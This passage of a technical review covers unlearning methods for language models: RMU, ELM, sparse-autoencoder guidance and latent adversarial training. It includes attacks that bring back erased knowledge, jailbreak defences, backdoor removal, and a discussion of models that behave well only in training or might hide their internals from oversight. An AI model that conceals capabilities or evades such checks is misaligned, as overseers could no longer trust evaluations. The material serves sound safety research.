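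Later layers can restore an erased property, so Belrose and colleagues also tried LEACE at every layer of several language models. Using these methods to make a language model forget a subject raises two further difficulties. They need examples labelled with the property, which is simple for gender but much harder for everything a model knows about culturing viruses. All except gradient reversal also leave the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the edit.

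## Training a model to displace its own representations

To store an edit in a model's weights, developers can choose target representations for unwanted text and fine-tune the model until it produces them on its own. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed together with the WMDP test, works this way and has become a common baseline for later methods. It needs no probe and no labels beyond the division of texts into a forget set and a retain set, so it can be applied to a subject as broad as biological weapons.

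### The RMU loss, term by term

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference while the weights of the other change. For each token $t$, the frozen copy computes a vector $h_0(t)$ after some chosen layer $\ell$, and the copy in training computes $h(t)$. At the start, RMU draws a random vector $u$ of length one and multiplies it by a constant $c$. The result, $c\,u$, is the target for every token of every forget-set text, and it stays the same throughout training. The forget loss is the average squared distance from that target:

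$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\right],$$

where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text. The retain loss is the average squared distance between the two copies on retain-set texts:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\right].$$

Training minimises $L_{\text{forget}}+\alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the penalty for disturbing the representations of ordinary text. Suppose the vectors had two dimensions, with $u=(0.6,0.8)$ and $c=10$, so that the target is $(6,8)$. A forget-set token at $(1,2)$ would contribute $25+36=61$ to the loss. A retain-set token that had drifted from $(2,1)$ to $(2.1,1)$ would add only 0.01 if $\alpha$ were 1, but 50 with $\alpha=5{,}000$, the value that Li and colleagues first used for a 7-billion-parameter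 model.

The perturbation for a given forget-set token is the difference between the target and the token's original vector. It varies between tokens because their original vectors differ, while the target stays the same. The target is not adversarial, because no search selects $u$. Gradient descent instead optimises the weights to displace the representations of forget-set texts and leave those of the other texts unchanged.

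RMU's random targets are fairly similar from one run to the next. RMU draws each entry of $u$ between 0 and 1 before rescaling, so none is negative. The average product of two such entries is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two vectors drawn uniformly from all possible directions would be almost perpendicular.

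Li and colleagues found that they could compute the loss at layer $\ell$ and update only the weights of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$. This saves memory and leaves every later layer unchanged. To unlearn both biology and cybersecurity, they alternated updates between the two subjects. The finished model receives no label marking hazardous text, so the three retrained layers have to recognise such text as well as displace its representations. Harmless questions that share vocabulary with hazardous text can trigger the same displacement.

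### A meaningful direction, then a random one

The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* calls the method Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT) and describes a different target, based on a direction that has a meaning. CUT subtracts the model's representation of a prompt about an expert in the subject from its representation of a prompt about a novice, then pushes forget-set activations along the difference. This would seem to make the model treat hazardous text as a novice would.

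The later version replaced the difference with a random vector and renamed the method RMU. Li and colleagues had concluded that the effect came from making the activations longer and that the direction contributed little. On their account, later layers have trouble processing the enlarged vectors. If so, CUT disrupted the input to the later layers rather than turning the model into a novice, and almost any long vector would have worked.

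Scores from the two versions allow a rough check. Each cell shows accuracy before and after unlearning, and guessing would give 25 per cent.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CUT | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | CUT | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
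| Yi-34B | RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The random direction erases about as much as the meaningful one, and on Yi-34B it removes less general knowledge. The starting scores differ, probably because Li and colleagues removed several hundred questions from WMDP between the versions, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

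### The founding experiment

The biology forget set included the research papers that experts had used to write the WMDP questions. Li and colleagues did not train on the questions themselves, but the test is close to the training material. For cybersecurity, they collected text from GitHub, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive hacking content, and kept those that scored at least 9. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

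They also tested Zephyr on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This makes the public test a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, at least of the kind the same experts thought to ask about.

Three older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to differ from the original in its outputs on the forget set and match it on the retain set. It left biology accuracy at 43.8% and lowered MMLU to 51.2%. The model's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades its conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.43, compared with 7.10 after RMU. SSD, which weakens the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, left biology at 50.2% and lowered MMLU to 40.7%. LLMU barely reduced hazardous knowledge. The comparison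 somewhat favors RMU, because SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classification and SCRUB is known to struggle without most of the relevant training data.

Li and colleagues' evidence that RMU does more than hide knowledge is that linear probes score near chance, but these probes had little training data. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. For biology, that gave about 640 training examples, which is few for a probe whose input vectors have thousands of entries.

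Li and colleagues also tried to extract the answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for tokens to append to a prompt so that the model begins to comply. Against the original Yi-34B, it succeeded in fewer than 50 steps. Against the unlearned model, it was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on one A100 processor. They tested one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. They remarked that a method that changes three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it, and later attacks on RMU models have supported that suspicion.

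### What went missing besides the target

The small drop in MMLU conceals large losses in the subjects nearest to the forget sets. Li and colleagues gave these figures for CUT:

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |

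Accuracy on virology fell to chance in both models, although the MMLU questions on it are introductory. The damage was broader in the larger model, Yi-34B, which lost 38 points in computer security and 15 in college computer science, a subject it was not trained to forget. RMU repeated the main pattern on Zephyr, preserving accuracy in college biology and computer science but not in virology or computer security.

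Li and colleagues blame the use of Wikitext as the retain set, because it did not constrain where the erasure stopped between the forget set and ordinary biology.

In another experiment, CUT was used to remove one subject in MMLU from Zephyr while keeping a related one, with textbooks as the forget set. The results varied by subject. Removing law lowered accuracy in law from 56.7% to 22.9%, but it also lowered accuracy in jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4% and overall MMLU accuracy by almost 8 points. Removing economics lowered accuracy there from 60.2% to 29%, and in econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing physics had the least effect on the related subject. Accuracy in physics fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, while accuracy in mathematics fell only from 34.6% to 33.5%. But Zephyr's accuracy in mathematics was less than 10 points above chance before the edit, so it didn't have far to fall.

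### Why displaced representations yield nonsense

A model after RMU rarely declines a question about its forget set in a sensible way. More often it answers wrongly or produces gibberish. In 2025, Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, offered an explanation. They assume that training has worked, so that every token of a forget-set text reaches layer $\ell$ as $c\,u+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small random error. Let $g$ stand for all the layers after $\ell$, and $W$ for the unembedding matrix, which produces the next-token scores (logits). For small errors,

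$$W\,g(c\,u+\varepsilon)\;\approx\; W\,g(c\,u)+W J\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$ at the target.

The first term on the right is the same for every forget-set text. The second is noise, and if $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed, so are the scores. The formula doesn't depend on the wording of the question, so questions about two different viruses lead to the same scores apart from the noise, and the model's answer is unrelated to what the user asked.

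Dang and colleagues add that a larger $c$ should make the scores more random, since the variance of $c\,u$ grows with $c^2$. This is doubtful, because $u$ is fixed once training begins. The algebra also does not determine how confident the model will be, since a fixed set of scores could strongly favour one token.

They therefore gave Zephyr the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, had it generate 30 tokens for each, and recorded the highest score at every step. In the original model, the maximum scores were spread widely. After RMU, they clustered around a lower value in a roughly normal distribution, much as the analysis predicts. The maximum score measures the model's certainty only indirectly, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but lower maximum scores usually go with less certain predictions.

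Dang and colleagues also checked the assumption behind the formula by computing the cosine between $u$ and the representations of forget-set texts. With $c$ at 1, many of the representations pointed in other directions. With $c$ at 5 or 10, the distribution of cosines peaked near 1.0, so nearly all the representations pointed in the direction of $u$. Larger values of $c$ also lowered WMDP accuracy further and faster, but caused a significant drop in MMLU accuracy.

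The same approximation explains why GCG failed. At each step, the attack uses a gradient to estimate which token swap would most help to produce the wanted answer. If the vector at layer $\ell$ is close to $c\,u$ whatever the user types, the gradient is close to zero for every token and can't guide the search. The attack would therefore have failed even if the later layers still held every fact about the subject, so the seven hours of failed optimisation are much weaker evidence of forgetting than they seem.

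### Longer vectors for later layers

Dang and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr at every layer from 3 to 31, with $c$ fixed at 6.5. It worked in layers 3 to 10 and largely failed from layer 11 on. The length of the representations explains the pattern. In the early layers, forget-set vectors started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length hardly changed, and the forget loss did not fall.

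A likely reason is that the three layers being trained can only add to what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. If the existing vector is short, they can make it negligible by comparison by adding one large constant vector. To reduce a long vector to length 6.5, they would have to add the negative of most of its content, and that content differs from token to token.

Dang and colleagues added a fixed disturbance to the average forget-set representation and measured how far each later layer's output moved, relative to the size of that output. The relative change was smaller in deeper layers of Zephyr, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, so a later layer needs a larger disturbance to change its output by the same proportion.

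Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the constant $c$ with a multiple of the original vector's length:

$$\text{target}=\beta\,\lVert h_0\rVert\,u .$$

Adaptive RMU uses $\beta = 5$, chosen after trying four values, so a forget-set vector of length 4 gets a target of length 20, and one of length 30 gets a target of length 150. In layers 11 to 31, it lowered biology accuracy by an average of 15.6 points more than RMU did, and cybersecurity accuracy by 9.6 points more. At layer 7, where RMU already works, biology accuracy fell to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU, and cybersecurity accuracy fell to 26.5%, compared with 28.8%. MMLU accuracy was 55.0% with Adaptive RMU and 56.8% with RMU.

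At layer 7, the adaptive method is hard to call an improvement, since both methods leave the model close to guessing and the adaptive one removes more general knowledge. It does better in the later layers, but its target grows with depth while the other method's stays at 6.5 throughout. Tuning $c$ separately for each layer might have closed much of the gap. Dang and colleagues argue for the adaptive rule partly because it spares developers this search, although someone still has to pick $\beta$ by hand.

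### Aiming for "unknown"

RMU pushes forgotten representations toward a target that has no meaning and is unlike any vector an unmodified model would produce. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, instead aim for a state that occurs naturally, when a language model processes names that were absent from its training data. If the representation of "Stephen King" looked like that of an invented name, the model would treat the novelist's name as an unfamiliar one.

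They look for the difference between familiar and unfamiliar names with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. The hope is that each latent corresponds to one recognisable feature. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Feed the model a set of known names, drawn from a source such as Wikipedia, and a set of unknown ones, such as the invented authors of TOFU.
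2. At the last token of each name, note which latents are active.
3. For each latent, subtract its frequency among unknown names from its frequency among known names. A result above 0.4 marks a "known" latent, and a result below −0.4 marks an "unknown" latent.
4. Fine-tune the model so that the target's name switches the known latents off and the unknown latents on.

If $z_j$ is the input to latent $j$ before its activation function, the loss at a layer is

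$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{known}}\max(z_j+1,\,0)\;+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{unknown}}\max(1-z_j,\,0).$$

A known latent with an input of 3 adds 4 to the loss, and it adds nothing once the input falls to −1. An unknown latent adds nothing once its input reaches 1. Training therefore has a natural end, unlike gradient ascent, the older approach of raising the model's loss on unwanted text. Yamashita and colleagues say gradient ascent tends to wreck the model because it has no such end. Their own method became unstable when they trained all layers at once, so they train one randomly chosen layer at each step. The loss has no term for preserving other knowledge, so they stopped every method, including the baselines, before its score on unrelated facts dropped by more than 10%.

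The test used questions about 100 real people from the RWKU dataset. The forget score is the percentage of answers that contain the correct fact. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new method lowered it from 81.1% to 46.8%, while the best version of RMU lowered it to 56.9%. On Gemma 2 9B, the new method lowered it from 80.1% to 57.1%, and RMU lowered it to 73.9%. Scores on facts about other people hardly changed with either method.

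So the model still answered correctly about half the time, which is far from forgetting. Llama answered 37.9% of plain questions about the targets correctly, but 56.3% of adversarial questions, which were written to get around the unlearning.

Yamashita and colleagues attribute RMU's weaker result to its meaningless target, but the choice of training text may also have contributed. On Llama, RMU's forget score was 79.2% when they trained on passages about the person, 74.4% with the full name and 56.9% with only the name's last token. That range is more than twice the gap between the best RMU run and the new method. On Gemma, the choice of text made almost no difference, and every version of RMU lowered MMLU by at least 7 points. The methods also differ in which layers they train, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a meaningful target.

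Yamashita and colleagues also examined what remained in the activations for 20 targets after longer training, which ran until the model gave no correct answers or had completed 200 passes. They translated the vector at the end of each name into the 50 tokens it most resembles and measured what share of those tokens appear in passages about that person. Gradient ascent left this share virtually unchanged, even where it had stopped the model from answering correctly. The new method reduced it considerably, especially in the middle and later layers. The "unknown" latents also became active, but this is weak support because the loss trained the model to activate them. The token share is better evidence because training did not optimize it directly.

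### Keeping the output readable

Incoherent output is useless to a person with a legitimate question, and it reveals that someone has tampered with the model on that subject. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) try to avoid such output by specifying what the model should produce in place of the erased content. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses CUT's contrast between novice and expert but applies it to next-token probabilities, which changes the activations only indirectly.

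For each forget-set text, they run the original model three times: once on the plain text, once after a prefix that attributes the text to an expert ($c_-$), and once after a prefix that attributes it to a novice ($c_+$). The training target for the next token $x_t$ is

$$P^{\text{erased}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\mid c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\mid c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta},$$

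where $x_{<t}$ is the preceding text and $\eta$ controls the strength. Suppose that a technical term has a probability of 0.30 on the plain text, 0.05 after the novice prefix and 0.50 after the expert one, while a vague everyday word has 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10. With $\eta=1$, the term's weight becomes $0.30\times0.1=0.03$ and the vague word's becomes $0.10\times3=0.30$. The term was three times as likely as the vague word, and now it is a tenth as likely. Both words still fit the sentence, because all the probabilities come from a working language model.

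Fine-tuning then trains the model to reproduce these probabilities on the forget set and its original ones on the retain set. Smaller models sometimes still produced incoherent text, so Gandikota and colleagues added a fluency term, which trains the model on continuations sampled from the modified probabilities. The fine-tuning updates low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights in the early layers.

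To measure fluency, they gave the edited models prompts from the forget set and used a different language model to compute the perplexity of the output. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to that model.

| Model | Edit | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
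| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 71.2 | 45.3 | 62.1 | 9.1 |
| | RMU | 49.4 | 37.0 | 40.1 | 4.1 |
| | ELM | 33.3 | 26.6 | 57.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |

On Zephyr, ELM and RMU erase equally well. ELM produces much more natural text but loses about one more point on MMLU. RepNoise, which trains the representations of harmful text to resemble random noise, also produced unnatural text on Zephyr, with a perplexity of 25.0.

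RMU has the lower perplexity on both Llama models, but this is weak evidence in its favor. RMU left much of the hazardous knowledge in place, and a model that can still discuss a subject will write fluently about it. Repetitive text also has low perplexity because it is easy to predict, which may be why RMU's text has lower perplexity than the original model's.

More surprisingly, RMU lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score by 22 points and still failed to erase its knowledge of biology. This suggests unsuitable settings as much as a flaw in the method. Dang and colleagues found that RMU's performance depends heavily on how $c$ compares with the length of the vectors at the chosen layer, and this length varies between models. The result of a comparison on a new model therefore depends partly on how carefully researchers tuned the baseline.

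Gandikota and colleagues also applied ELM to two larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered biology accuracy from 82.7% to 33.1%, while MMLU fell from 80.8% to 78.4%. Leaving out the fluency term hardly changed the results, and the text from Llama 3 70B even became slightly more predictable. They attribute this to larger models distinguishing more precisely between what an expert and a novice would write. They did not run RMU on either model, so it remains unclear whether RMU's incoherence would also decrease in larger models.

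## Training a model against perturbations that bring the information back

RMU retrains only three early layers, so the later layers may still hold what the model needs to answer a question about viruses. A small change to the displaced vector might then be enough to bring the answer back. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for such changes while the model is still in training. An inner loop finds the perturbation that best restores the unwanted content, and an outer loop adjusts the weights so that the model withholds the content anyway. ("Latent" refers to the internal representations, which many papers call latents.)

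### The Agent and the Surgeon

Researchers had perturbed the hidden layers of image classifiers during training since at least 2018, mostly to make them less sensitive to altered images. Adam Jermyn's post *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed the technique for a different problem, in which a model behaves well in training because it recognises that it is being trained, then behaves badly in use. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that expose the bad behaviour, and it may never find one. Jermyn's example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem, so a search over inputs would have to solve the problem. But the solution must trigger the misbehaviour by changing the model's activations, and a search over activations can make that change directly.

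Jermyn calls the model in training the Agent and the search procedure the Surgeon. One round goes as follows:

1. The Agent processes an input and produces its activations and an output.
2. The Surgeon searches for a change to the activations that makes the Agent do as badly as possible on the loss.
3. Training updates the Agent's weights to lower that loss, treating the Surgeon's change as a constant.

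The Surgeon needs limits because its task is otherwise too easy. Suppose the aim is a language model that never writes the word "kill". A Surgeon with access to the final layer can always push the activations toward that word, and no training of the earlier layers will help. Jermyn would therefore keep it out of the last few layers. He would also let it change only a small share of the activations in a layer, perhaps 10%, because otherwise it could replace the model's whole state. The size of each change needs a limit too, since one extreme value can break the output in ways unrelated to the target behaviour. If the limits are too loose, the Surgeon always succeeds and the Agent learns nothing, though this failure is easy to notice. Jermyn suggests starting with tight limits and loosening them as the Agent improves.

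A reader pointed out a weakness in limiting the change to each activation separately. Suppose the switch is a single activation that is normally very small and becomes very large only when the model sees the solution. A small change to that activation will not flip the switch. The reader proposed limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones. Later work mostly did this by limiting the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

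Another reader asked why the training wouldn't push the Agent to encrypt its internals, so that the Surgeon could find nothing to change. Someone in the thread agreed that this can happen. This is a serious worry for erasure, because a model could pass the training by storing the information in a form that this search does not reach. Gradient reversal failed in a similar way when the gender signal moved to directions that the current probe did not read.

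### The two objectives

Let $f$ be the layers before the perturbation and $g$ the layers after it, so that the model's output for input $x_i$ is $g(f(x_i))$, and let $\theta$ be all the weights. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the objective

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} \mathcal L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr),$$

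where $y_i$ is the wanted output. This version is untargeted: the inner loop pushes the model away from the wanted output, in any direction. In the targeted version of Sheshadri and colleagues, the inner loop pulls the model toward a particular unwanted output $\tilde y_i$:

$$\delta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal L\bigl(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\bigr).$$

The outer loop then trains the weights to produce $y_i$ with $\delta_i^{*}$ in place. Both papers find the perturbation by projected gradient descent.

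For example, a model might be trained to answer "I don't know" instead of "Valparaíso" when asked where the invented novelist Nora Pell was born. A targeted perturbation succeeds only to the extent that it brings back "Valparaíso". An untargeted one also succeeds if the model answers "Antwerp" or writes gibberish, so much of the training may go into resisting perturbations that don't reveal the erased answer.

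When the forget set consists of documents, there is no wanted answer. The inner loop then finds the perturbation that makes the original text most probable, and the outer loop minimises

$$-\sum_{j}\log\bigl(1-P(t_j\mid t_{<j},\delta^{*})\bigr),$$

where $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the document. If the perturbation has restored a token to a probability of 0.9, that token contributes 2.3 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it contributes 0.1, so the pressure fades once the token has become unlikely. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a form of gradient ascent, but unlike the plain form it has a natural end.

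LAT can also be added to RMU. The inner loop still optimizes a perturbation to make the forget-set text probable, usually applying it at the layer just before the one where RMU measures its loss. The outer loop trains the weights to move the perturbed representation to RMU's random target. The retain loss is unchanged and is computed without a perturbation.

### Two ways to beat the opponent

A two-dimensional example shows what this training can achieve. Suppose a model answers "Valparaíso" whenever the score $w\cdot h$ is above zero, where $w=(3,4)$ is stored in the weights and $h=(2,1)$ is the representation of the question. The score is $3\cdot2+4\cdot1=10$, so the model gives the answer.

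An adversary who can move $h$ by a distance of at most 0.5 raises the score most by moving $h$ in the direction of $w$, which has length 5. The perturbation is $0.5\cdot(3,4)/5=(0.3,\,0.4)$, and it adds $0.9+1.6=2.5$ to the score. In general, a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ in this direction adds $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. To keep the model from revealing the information under this attack, training has to lower the score by 12.5 instead of 10.

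It can do this by shrinking $w$. At $w=(0,0)$ the score is zero for every representation, so no perturbation of $h$, however large, can change it. If the birthplace was stored only in $w$, the model no longer stores it.

Training can also leave $w$ alone and subtract a constant. With a constant of 13, the score is $-3$ normally and $-0.5$ under attack, so the model withholds the answer just as reliably. But the information is all still there. A perturbation of length 0.6 raises the score to zero, and a little fine-tuning that only lowers the constant restores the answer without any perturbation. A probe could also still detect differences in how strongly the representations point to Valparaíso.

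The gradient moves the model partly toward each solution. With the perturbation held fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to $w$ is $h+\delta=(2.3,\,1.4)$, compared with $(2,1)$ without an opponent. The difference, $(0.3,\,0.4)$, points along $w$, so every update shrinks $w$ slightly more than ordinary training would. The gradient with respect to the constant is the same in both cases. An opponent therefore makes training favor removal more, but doesn't rule out the other solution.

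The retain set may push training back toward the subtraction. If other answers depend on the same $w$, shrinking it raises the retain loss, while a subtraction that applies only to questions about Pell leaves that loss unchanged. We can't tell from a low loss under attack which of the two solutions training has found.

### Results without a target

Casper and colleagues wanted models that would withstand unforeseen failures, and used perturbed activations as a stand-in for those failures. They were not trying to defend against people who can edit a model's activations. Many of the perturbed activations could never arise from a real input, so the training covers more cases than a search over inputs. To keep the perturbed values plausible, they clipped each one to the range of values in the current batch of data.

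In each experiment, the researchers first implanted trojans, hidden responses that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: adversarial perturbation of a hidden layer (latent adversarial training, or LAT), the usual adversarial perturbation of the input, or random noise in a hidden layer. For text, the input perturbation changed the token embeddings.

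LAT succeeded most clearly in image classification. The tests covered ordinary pictures, 18 kinds of attack not used in training, and pictures containing the triggers. The best combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness all came from LAT. Perturbing the input pixels instead made most of the resulting networks more vulnerable to the new attacks than before. In a second task, recognising text about people being injured, LAT did best where ordinary and robust performance were most evenly balanced, but not at every balance between the two.

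The third experiment comes closest to unlearning. For each of two datasets, Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples along with eight trojans, then tried to make it forget the undesirable text by training only on desirable examples. On BeaverTails, whose labels mark each answer as harmless or harmful, LAT raised the loss on harmful text with less increase in the loss on harmless text than embedding perturbations caused. On Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected answers, the losses on the two kinds of answer rose and fell together under every method, probably because the answers are so alike.

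LAT removed the trojans better than embedding perturbations did in the experiment with Anthropic's data, but worse in the one with BeaverTails, although the trojans were the same. Each of the three kinds of training sometimes entrenched a trojan instead of removing it. Casper and colleagues chose the perturbed layer by hand after preliminary tests, and reported that LAT in the wrong layer can do worse than perturbing the input. They suggested targeted perturbations as a possible method for unlearning, but left them to future work.

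### Making a model forget Harry Potter

Sheshadri and colleagues, who included some of the people behind that suggestion, took it up. In most of their experiments, they perturbed the residual stream at four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the perturbation's size at each layer. They applied the perturbations only at the prompt's tokens, because the inner and outer loops use different completions.

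Their first unlearning test built on Who's Harry Potter, a method by Eldan and Russinovich. It fine-tunes a model on a version of the Harry Potter books in which generic expressions replace the names and other telling details. Sheshadri and colleagues added a second loss that pushes the model away from the original text. In the LAT version, the inner loop searches for the perturbation that makes the original text most probable.

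They then gave the models passages related to the books and had GPT-4 score the continuations. A continuation scored 1 if it contained a name or detail unique to Harry Potter that was not in the prompt, 0.2 if it contained only typical themes such as wizards, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average as a percentage. For the four harder versions of the test, they translated the prompts into Spanish, added a plea for help from someone who had forgotten the books, or put a summary of the series or the opening lines of the first book before the question.

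| Llama-2-7B-chat | MMLU | Spanish | Plea for help | Summary | Book text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 | 68.3 | 46.3 | 57.5 | 70.5 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 46.3 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| With the second loss | 45.6 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| With the second loss and LAT | 43.9 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

Fine-tuning on generic text had already removed most of the familiarity. LAT removed about half to two thirds of what was left, except in the test with the book's own text, where the difference was smaller than the standard error. It also lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, which is a fair amount to lose for removing a few remaining references.

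The result may depend on how the perturbation's size is limited. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a limit on Euclidean length ignores this. In a further test, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the space to allow larger perturbations in the directions where activations vary most, and trained low-rank adapters instead of the full weights. LAT now raised MMLU slightly, from 43.2% to 44.0%, but the familiarity score with a summary fell only from 13.0% to 11.9%. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one weakened the effect.

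### Hazardous knowledge and two examples

For the WMDP test they used Zephyr-7B, the model on which Li, Pan and colleagues had developed RMU, and added LAT to both RMU and gradient ascent. The forget sets contained documents but the test used multiple-choice questions, so the models had to generalise from one to the other.

Adding LAT to gradient ascent lowered biology accuracy from 37.4% to 26.9%. Adding it to RMU lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 28.4% to 24.4%, about what guessing would give. It also lowered RMU's scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 points on AGIEval, another collection of multiple-choice questions.

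Sheshadri and colleagues then tried to undo the unlearning with very little data. They picked two examples at random from the forget set, trained the model on that pair up to 20 times, and recorded the highest accuracy after 5, 10 or 20 steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Zephyr-7B | Biology after retraining | Cybersecurity after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original, never unlearned | 62.5 | 43.2 |
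| Gradient ascent | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0 | 31.0 |

After gradient ascent, retraining on two examples restored all of the lost accuracy in biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. LAT lowered the final accuracy after retraining in all four comparisons. Averaged over both methods and both subjects, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when LAT was not used, and 59.9% when it was.

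These percentages make LAT look somewhat better than it is, because the models trained with LAT started lower and had a wider gap to close. In cybersecurity, retraining added 6.6 points to the RMU model both with and without LAT. In biology, it added 25.6 points after gradient ascent alone and 28.5 points after gradient ascent with LAT. So LAT lowered the accuracy further, but retraining restored at least as many points as it did without LAT. The biology scores for RMU varied a lot between runs, with standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points, about as large as the difference between the scores.

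### Jailbreaks and backdoors

The same paper applied LAT to two problems in which the unwanted content is a behaviour. For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with refusal training and perturbations of the token embeddings. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 3.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% after refusal training alone. An attack that supplies the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue succeeded 6.8% of the time instead of 13.5%. The model's MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the combination matched or beat R2D2, an older method that trains against optimised prompts, on all but one measure, with less than 1/700 of the computation. People could still get around it, for instance by presenting a dangerous question as history homework.

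The same work also compared training against targeted and untargeted perturbations. Training against untargeted perturbations did less harm to general performance and protected the model about as well or slightly less well against most attacks. It was much less effective against prefilled answers and GCG, an attack that optimises a string of tokens.

The backdoor experiment resembles unlearning more closely, because the developer does not know which input will bring the content out. It used five models that others had built to respond harmfully to a secret keyword. Ordinary preference training, without knowledge of the keyword, did little to stop the harmful responses, but adding LAT made it effective for all five models. For one of the keywords, a reward model's harmlessness score was −6.95 for the original model, −1.27 after preference training alone, and 2.78 after training with LAT. In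 most cases, LAT lowered the MMLU score by less than one point.

### A method that is hard to tune

Sheshadri and colleagues describe LAT as difficult to configure. The results depended on the dataset, the perturbed layers and the size of the budget, and training was stable only when they mixed in ordinary fine-tuning and handled numerical errors carefully. The choice of layer mattered a great deal with RMU. When they applied the perturbation two layers before the one where RMU measures its loss, an otherwise suitable budget made the perturbation so strong that the model did not unlearn at all. Jermyn had predicted this failure for a Surgeon with too much freedom.

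*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods for making Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology. It attacked the resulting models with optimised prompts and with changes to their activations or weights.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WMDP biology | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MMLU |
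|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 |

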